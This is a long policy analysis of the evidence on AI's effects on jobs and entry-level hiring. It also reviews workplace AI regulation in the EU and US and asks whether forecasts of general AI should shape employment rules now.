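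Companies' results fit this picture of wide but shallow use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit, however small, was unchanged at 37%. If most companies can't detect a change in profit, a large change in their need for staff would be surprising.

Managers also report very little change in staffing. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

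The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the more recent round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers had barely changed in two years and were similar for large and small firms. But such questions may miss slower hiring, because a manager who would have hired two more people without AI may not count the missing hires as a change.

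### Layoffs are a poor measure

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The cuts are just over one in 800 US jobs, and employers' explanations for them are unreliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined several well-known layoffs that companies linked to AI. When Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, it said AI was allowing it to work with smaller teams. But it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. The cuts made in anticipation are real job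 losses, but they reflect executives' expectations of AI rather than what it can do.

Official filings suggest the opposite, though they may be no more accurate. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, and its filing covered 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. A company has little reason to mention AI to a labour department, even if it would do so to impress investors.

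Companies can also shrink without layoffs. If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces nobody, it will be a third smaller in about two and a half years. An early effect of AI should therefore appear in hiring.

### What the hiring studies found

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs.

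The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used for the projection. If the old trend overstates normal growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year from 2019 to 2026, that accounts for the entire gap. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a projection.

The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. Its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) stresses that employers were hiring fewer young people, not firing them.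 The Intellectualist's *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (2026) similarly reports that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 enter exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022.

Other studies find no effect on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They sorted the occupations by how much people actually used Anthropic's Claude for that work, then compared how wages and employment changed in the heavy-use and light-use groups after 2023, so anything that affected both groups equally should cancel out. They detected no difference in employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavy-use group.

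They conclude that firms are using AI to hold down pay instead of cutting jobs, but the details make this doubtful. The decline was 24.3% among service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect, which is odd for a technology used mostly in offices. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the post-pandemic labour shortages, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal.

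In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve conducted mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) called AI's effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". Software is a partial exception. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the shortfall may be engineers who started their own businesses.

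A real effect on young workers could easily coexist with no visible effect on the total. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce, and a quarter of them work in exposed occupations. A 13% fall among those workers lowers total employment by

0.08 × 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.0026, or about 0.26%.

Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would hide a change that small, but it would matter a great deal to new graduates.

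### What else could explain the missing jobs

Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and many firms hired far more office staff in 2021 and 2022 than they needed. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers behind the 1.5 million figure name both as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, insurance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022. ChatGPT had just come out, and almost a year later fewer than one firm in 25 was using AI to produce anything. AI can't have started the decline, though it may be prolonging it.

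A lack of population growth is another possible cause. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, notes that the US working-age population has stopped growing, so extending the 2005 to 2019 trend may require more workers than now exist. But a general shortage of workers can't easily explain why office jobs fell while other employers added millions of jobs.

The Stanford study accounts for some of these explanations by comparing workers within the same firm. If high interest rates make a company cut all hiring equally, the comparison removes the effect. It can't fully remove the effect of over-hiring, because technology companies took on especially large numbers of young programmers, whose occupation is also among the most exposed to AI. The concentration of the decline among young workers doesn't settle whether AI is the cause either, because a company that wants fewer staff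 for any reason usually stops recruiting first, and recruits are mostly young.

More recent evidence makes it more likely that AI has contributed to weak entry-level hiring. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general hiring slump would reduce all postings but not necessarily the entry-level share. However, the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when companies may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

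### What employment data can say about general AI

A quiet job market should lower someone's estimate that general AI is near only if they would have expected a disturbed one by now. Suppose a person gives even odds that general AI will exist within five years. They think small employment effects in 2026 are 80% likely if it will, and 95% likely if it won't. After seeing small effects, they should put the chance of general AI within five years at

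(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46, or 46%.

The inputs are only illustrative, but the drop is small unless early effects seemed very likely. Most forecasters, including Todd, didn't expect large effects by now.

Employment data also lag behind the technology. The Apollo study ends in 2025, before most of AI's improvement on freelance projects. The model that does best on those projects came out only in November 2026, so employers have hardly had time to try it, let alone change their hiring plans.

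The data count against the claim that general AI is already here, if that means AI that can do nearly every desk job well for less than a salary. Even cautious employers would have filled some vacancies with such a system, and new companies would have used it to undercut older ones. More than a third of companies report some effect on profit, but such a system would have had a far larger effect.

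Job losses wouldn't prove that general AI was close, either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator, and automating that job took no machine intelligence. Falling employment would be stronger evidence if it affected experienced people in many unrelated office occupations while output in those industries kept growing, and if companies were already using AI to do the missing staff's work rather than just expecting to.

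## What do workplace AI laws regulate today, and does it depend on general AI?

Workplace AI laws regulate how employers use software for tasks such as screening applicants, rating staff, assigning work and dismissing people. They cover a simple scoring program as well as a model that can do most of an office job, so none of them depends on general AI. But several of the most important rules were not yet in force in early December 2026, because legislators had delayed or rewritten them.

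### The harms behind the rules

Algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers, can do harm even when the software is very simple. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors. According to the EEOC, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified people. Software can do this just by comparing a birth date with a cut-off, and the applicants lose the job just as they would if a sophisticated model had rejected them. One applicant discovered the problem by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

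Surveillance is another common complaint. In December 2023, France's data-protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company for monitoring staff too closely. Workers' handheld scanners recorded every idle period of ten minutes or more and flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.

Workers also complain about decisions that nobody explains. Uber dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic.

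Software can also make work more intense. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link may not be causal, because employers may monitor already stressful jobs most closely. Such monitoring is common. In an EU survey published in October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

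### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and it sorts most AI systems by the risk of their intended use. Its high-risk uses include employment, a category that covers systems for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and assessing candidates. The category also covers systems for deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and rating performance, and allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best routes to drivers it rates as reliable falls within this category, but one that gives each delivery to the nearest van probably does not.

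Companies that supply a high-risk system will have to test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to put trained people in charge of the system, tell workers and their representatives before using it, and tell applicants when it plays a part in a decision about them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and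 August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the high-risk standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the EU has postponed this problem without fixing it.

The amendment also affects physical safety at work. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and so doesn't brake. The Digital Omnibus took machinery like this out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate rules on machinery.

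The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. For example, an employer may not use AI to judge from call-centre workers' voices whether they are cheerful. The Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering only biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that guesses someone's mood from the wording of their emails falls outside it.

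One part of the Act does depend on how general a model is. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind today's chatbots already meet this definition, and the duties have applied since August 2025. They cover documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, severe risks to society. They don't govern how an employer treats its staff, and they wouldn't change if a model matched humans at everything.

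### Data protection and platform work in the EU

Until December 2027, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main EU-wide check on hiring software, along with discrimination law. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a computer makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Even where an exception applies, the person can usually demand that a human reconsider the decision.

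The weak point is the word "solely", because a company can have someone click "approve" after every automated decision. Courts have partly closed this gap. The Amsterdam court looked at what Uber's reviewers had actually done, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a job applicant's score. But the GDPR protects personal data rather than working conditions, so, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

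The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The EU has about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, whether or not those systems use AI. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for a review. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. The directive also presumes that a platform worker is an employee, though the company can try to rebut this.

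Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law. In France, legislation is still being drafted, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, so a courier there generally can't use the directive against a delivery company yet.

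In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover ordinary employees too. The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped her colleagues would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

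### State and city laws in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI in employment, so the specific rules come from states and cities. New York City was among the first to act. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of any tool that largely decides whom they hire or promote. The auditor calculates, for each sex and ethnic group,

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

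If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. US regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires the employer to publish the result, but not to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

Few employers seem to have complied. Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found audits from only 18. Kelley and Rogers, in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, note that the responsible city agency can't start investigations itself and had received no complaints as of 2024. They think this may be partly because few employers were using such tools. Missing audits alone don't show whether employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. But when state auditors re-examined 32 companies among which the agency had found only one violation, they found at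 least 17 possible violations. The law therefore looks weakly enforced as well as narrow.

Illinois instead added AI to its existing discrimination law, a change AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, or use postcodes as a stand-in for race. They must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

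Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024 that would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state never applied it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, according to the law firm Ogletree. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires notices, records and human review.

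Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC wants stronger rules.

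California's new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only to larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. They also cover only software used to "substantially replace" human decision-making. Separate state regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that California's discrimination law covers automated hiring and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

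The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to start on time. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself overturn those laws, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported in June that a federal bill to override state laws was stuck in committee.

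| Rule | Workplace use that triggers it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Recruiting, rating, monitoring, promoting or dismissing people | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR | Significant decisions that a computer makes alone | In force since 2018 |
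| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring and decisions about platform workers | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| Quality Jobs Act | Algorithmic management in ordinary jobs | Commission preparing a proposal |
| New York City | Tools that largely decide hiring or promotion | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois | AI with a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Software that materially influences a decision | Starts 1 January 2027 |
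| California privacy rules | Software that replaces human decision-making | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### One hiring tool under two laws

Suppose a company in Denver receives 400 applications for a bookkeeping job in 2027. A program scores each one from 0 to 100 and forwards the top 50 to a recruiter. One applicant scores 41, and nobody reads her CV. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the case would go as follows:

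1. The program processes personal data and produces a score, and the score determines who stays in the running. It therefore "materially influences" an employment decision, and the law applies.
2. Before using the program, the company has to give notice of it. A prominent statement on its careers page is enough. The developer must already have told the company what the program is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data went into training it.
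3. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the company has to explain the decision and the program's part in it in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
4. She can correct a factual mistake, such as a missing qualification, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the original evidence and doesn't default to the score.
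5. If the company ignores all this, she can't sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to put things right first. She can still sue under existing discrimination law.

The fourth step has a large exception, because the company must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 350 rejected applicants asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, the company would need about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks. It could plausibly argue that this was unreasonable, though far fewer people would probably ask.

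If the same company used the program in Munich in 2028, most of the required work would come before anyone applied. The developer would have to assess the program's risks, check the quality of its training data, prepare technical documentation and register the program in an EU database. The employer would have to appoint a trained overseer, keep the program's logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. The rejected bookkeeper could ask for an explanation of the program's role and the main reasons for the decision. Because nobody had read her CV, the GDPR would probably also apply. The company would need to show that an exception applied, and would usually have to let a person reconsider her case, even if doing so was not "commercially reasonable".

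An employer's duties can depend more on how people use a program than on how advanced it is. If a Californian recruiter with the authority to decide read all 400 CVs and treated the scores as one piece of evidence, the state's privacy rules on automated decisions would no longer apply. Colorado's law would still apply as long as the scores affected the outcome. But if the company replaced the scoring program with GPT-6 Astra and used it in the same way, its duties as an employer would hardly change in any of these places.

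### When one agent does many jobs

Rules based on use are easiest to apply when each tool has one use. A single general-purpose agent can answer customers' emails, draft a rota and summarise employees' performance. Colorado's law leaves out customer service triage and routine scheduling, but it would cover the performance summary if a manager relied on its recommendation to dismiss someone. The employer therefore has to notice when the agent moves from an excluded task to a covered one, which is difficult if any manager can type any request.

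Colorado's lawmakers exempted general chatbots on two conditions. The supplier's terms must forbid using the output in consequential decisions, and nobody may have marketed, configured or "intended" the chatbot for such decisions. A manager who asks a chatbot to rank applicants presumably intends that use, so the exemption shouldn't protect the employer. But the wording leaves room for argument over whose intention counts, and the employer may not know about the request.

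Summaries raise a similar problem, because the Colorado law doesn't cover a tool used only to summarise information for human review. This exemption suits a program that copies dates and job titles into a table, but a more capable model has to select what is important, and leaving out an applicant's best achievement can get the application rejected just as a low score can. For consequential decisions, the exemption stops applying if the tool makes an inference that materially influences the outcome, but an applicant would have trouble proving that an omission had that effect.

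The AI Act regulates a system according to the purpose its provider intends. An employer that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool takes on the provider's legal duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A small firm could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting a system it bought as an office assistant. This prevents employers from avoiding the rules by using tools that aren't labelled for hiring, but many firms won't have the expertise or the access to the model to test and document a system properly.

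### Can people oversee a system that outperforms them?

Most of these laws rely on human review. Review works well when a person can spot the machine's mistakes, but this gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose a system gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a human reviewer gets 15% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

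1,000 × (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 185 cases

The system will be right in about 143 of these disagreements, or 77%. A reviewer who overruled it every time would triple the errors, from 50 to 150, but never overruling it would make the review pointless. Colorado's law requires the reviewer not to default to the system's output, although in this example defaulting would usually give the right answer.

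Human review can still be useful despite this calculation, because people who ask for a review often know something the system didn't, such as that it has confused them with someone else. Their cases are more likely than average to contain a mistake, and the reviewer sees evidence that the system never had. In hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, so a company may also have little basis for claiming that its system is right 95% of the time.

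However, reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to find a pattern. A system could be more accurate than people overall and still reject too many women, and a reviewer looking at one file couldn't tell. Statistical audits such as New York City's can detect this even if the auditor couldn't do the system's job. As AI improves, audits of many decisions will probably become more useful than having a supervisor check each one, although individuals will still need a way to challenge mistakes in their own cases.

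### Who is responsible, the supplier or the employer?

Employers usually buy this software from a supplier, so each can blame the other if it discriminates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about widely used screening software, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier can face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that use its product. The ruling let the case go ahead but didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

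Colorado divides liability for unlawful discrimination according to fault. A developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither side can use a contract to shift responsibility for its own discrimination to the other, but a developer that met its documentation duties may protect itself by contract against uses it didn't intend. These rules seem fair for a program sold to screen bookkeepers. But the developer of a general-purpose agent can forbid its use in hiring and leave most of the risk with the employer, even though the developer knows much more about how the model behaves.

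Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible when they buy software from outside suppliers, who would also be accountable for flawed products. This is simpler for workers, who know who their employer is but may never have heard of the supplier. It also gives employers a reason to ask hard questions before buying.

### Is existing employment law enough?

Kelley and Rogers argue that much of the new legislation is unnecessary or badly made. US discrimination law already makes an employer liable whether a manager or a program rejects someone because of race, sex or age. They criticise lawmakers for acting in haste, sometimes without defining "AI", and for creating a patchwork of rules that is hard for national employers to follow. Colorado's 2024 law gives their argument some support. The governor signed it with a list of reservations, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

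The iTutorGroup case also supports the argument that existing law is enough, since the EEOC won a settlement without an AI law. But it shows the argument's weakness too, because the case depended on an applicant who thought to apply twice with different birth dates. Most rejected applicants never learn that a program was involved, let alone how it treated others, and they can't enforce their rights if they don't know of a violation. Notices and audits address this problem, although New York City's experience suggests that they achieve little unless someone checks that employers comply.

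Federal enforcement has also become less dependable. Employers can break US law by using a test that disadvantages one group without good reason, even if they didn't mean to discriminate. This doctrine, called disparate impact, is especially relevant to software because software has no motives. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for lawyers and statisticians themselves or find a law firm that will risk not being paid.

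Existing law is weakest on work intensity. A program that sets a punishing pace for everyone doesn't discriminate, and may use personal data lawfully. Even in the EU, health and safety law refers only implicitly to psychosocial risks, such as stress from excessive demands. EPRS's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) finds that no EU instrument sets requirements to prevent them. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want employers to assess these risks before they introduce a system, and to negotiate its design with workers. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, but the result is evidence against the objection that consulting workers must make new technology less productive.

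## Should the expected arrival date change workplace rules now?

The expected arrival date of general AI should change some workplace rules but not others. A job applicant needs protection from bad hiring software whether general AI arrives in 2028 or 2080. The date matters more for retraining, and most for permanent income support and the taxes to pay for it. Such support and taxes make sense mainly if many people lose their jobs and can't find others. Legislators could set up some of that support now and decide later how much of it to use.

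### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating any new technology. Early on, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A company that has just bought hiring software could drop it within a week, but it has no record of which applicants the software wrongly rejects. Ten years later the company may have those records, but by then it will have let its recruiters go and designed every vacancy around the software.

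Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and looking for mistakes early. This applies to laws as well as machines. A legislature can repeal a duty to file a report much more easily than it can withdraw a benefit that millions of people live on.

### Deal with present harms first

Some scholars who thought general AI was far off still wanted new workplace law immediately. In *Future Work*, Hirsch (2019) wrote that "true AI" was very far off, if achievable at all, partly because computers needed far more examples than people do to learn. But employers were already using simpler software to hire, schedule and pay people, and he thought US employment law was too old and fragmented to deal with this. His most ambitious proposal was a single "Law of Work" that would also protect people who aren't formally employees.

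Some of Hirsch's technical judgements have aged badly, such as his claim that AI couldn't successfully draft legal documents. His case for reform has lasted better because it depended on software that employers already had. He also expected new technology to cause significant job losses without "true AI", which he defined as something close to a conscious mind. Thinking that general AI is far off is therefore no reason to ignore job losses.

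In the Economic Policy Institute report *Federal AI legislation*, Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas (2024) consider mass joblessness highly unlikely. They argue that unemployment rises when the economy's capacity to produce outgrows total spending, and that governments can raise spending quickly through budgets and interest rates. In the past, faster productivity growth has coincided with lower unemployment. They would rather strengthen workers' bargaining power, especially through unions, than write rules for the latest tool, because an employer can do the same harm with a different one.

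Their economic argument is weaker for general AI than for earlier machines. When tractors replaced farmhands, extra spending created other jobs because only people could do them. If AI could do those jobs too, for less than a salary, some of that spending would go on computing instead of wages. But their recommendations don't depend on the forecast. For example, a union can negotiate over a warehouse quota whether a simple program or a general AI sets it.

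Recent laws give little support to the claim that talk of general AI distracts legislators from present harms. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed four workplace AI laws, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and another makes them disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. The same union federation sponsored both. Legislators' attention is limited, but these laws deal with both present harms and future job losses.

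### Prepare now, because laws take years

The opposite argument starts from how slowly governments act. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, says that when he was building internet platforms early in his career, he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did". His remark appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of statements supporting a bill to fund training and a stronger safety net. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that experts project AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters expect general AI within one to four years, and treat this as a reason for urgency.

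European experience supports the claim that rulemaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and only four of the 27 member states met the deadline for writing it into national law, which fell five years later. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules on hiring software will start in December 2027.

Governments can approve policies faster in an emergency, but they can't always build the systems to deliver them as quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress took weeks to create extra unemployment benefits for the pandemic. It chose a flat $600 a week partly because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Many low-paid workers therefore received more than they had earned, while other people waited months for their first payment. The US Government Accountability Office later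 estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

This is a good argument for improving payment systems and records early. It is a weaker argument for choosing a specific response to mass unemployment now, because nobody knows which jobs would go first or how long people would be out of work. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* takes a sensible middle course, accepting that the pace and scale of job loss are uncertain but arguing that this doesn't excuse failing to help workers today.

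### Wait until the technology is clearer

People who want to wait worry more about the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that regulators know too little about a technology early on. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the following year, and lawmakers added a chapter on these models to the final Act. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it applied.

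Early rules also have drawbacks. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's new laws on dismissals and layoff notices because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Sarma and colleagues argue that such costs tend to favour large, established companies over new ones, and that nobody can count the innovations a rule prevented.

But the history of the AI Act only partly supports waiting. Its 2021 draft classed software for recruiting, promoting and dismissing people as high-risk. That part survived because it described what employers do with the software rather than how the software works. Legislatures can avoid many drafting mistakes by writing rules this way.

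Waiting also assumes that legislators will notice when the rules need to change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, found that only 5% of the foreign policy experts it surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. They were answering about AI governance in general, and few of them specialise in employment law. Still, their answers are worrying for workplace policy, because employers can shrink a profession over years just by not replacing people who leave, without any sudden event that would prompt legislators to act.

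Waiting to change the rules is less risky if governments collect better data in the meantime. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan push for this in the US Senate, and reports that experts think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, not mass unemployment. The data would be useful in either case, as long as collection starts early enough to record conditions before the change.

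### Choose measures that pay either way

The remaining option is to start with measures that would be worth having even if general AI never came. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". A laid-off accountant has the same rent to pay whether the cause was AI or a recession. Covering every job loss also means that nobody has to prove what caused it.

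The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, mostly takes this approach. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit. The weekly payment would be the smaller of the state's maximum and

benefit = 0.75 × earnings in the worker's best recent quarter / 13

A worker who earned $15,600 in that quarter, or $1,200 a week, would get $900 a week unless the state's maximum was lower. States couldn't set the maximum below two-thirds of their average weekly wage. If that average was also $1,200, the worker would get at least $800 a week.

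These rules would take effect by January 2028 and would help in any recession. The bill would also support gig workers and others who now fall outside the system through a jobseeker's allowance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Another part, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by AI while they retrain, but it will be harder to run if officials have to decide whether AI caused each job loss.

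Unemployment insurance is built to support people between jobs, and it could still fail if general AI arrived. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies, partly because a year of benefits only postpones the problem if no comparable job appears. US employers also fund the system through payroll taxes, so a fall in employment would reduce its income just as claims rose.

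### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. All the inputs are illustrative. Let *C* be the cost of preparing, *L* the loss if general AI arrives and nobody has prepared, *e* the share of that loss that preparation would avoid, and *p* the chance of arrival during the period. Preparing is worth it when

p × L × e > C

If *C* is 1, *L* is 20 and *e* is 0.25, preparation would save 5 if general AI arrived. Preparation therefore breaks even when *p* is 1/5, or 20%.

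| Published forecast | Chance of arrival | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Above |
| Ege Erdil, full automation | 50% by 2040 | Above |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | About 20% by 2039 | Equal |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL combined | 20% by 2048 | Equal |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | 10% by 2037 | Below |

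Someone who trusts the expert panel would find the decision almost perfectly balanced for the period to 2039, so small changes in the other inputs would settle it. This table shows the break-even chance for different values of *L* and *e*:

| | e = 0.10 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| L = 20 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| L = 50 | 20% | 8% | 4% |

The break-even chance ranges from 4% to 100%, so two people with the same forecast could reach opposite conclusions. Arguing about the date wouldn't help them agree. They would do better to ask how much a particular measure would achieve.

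The calculation also treats *L* as certain once general AI arrives. If its arrival had only a 50% chance of causing mass job losses, the break-even chance in the original example would double to 40%.

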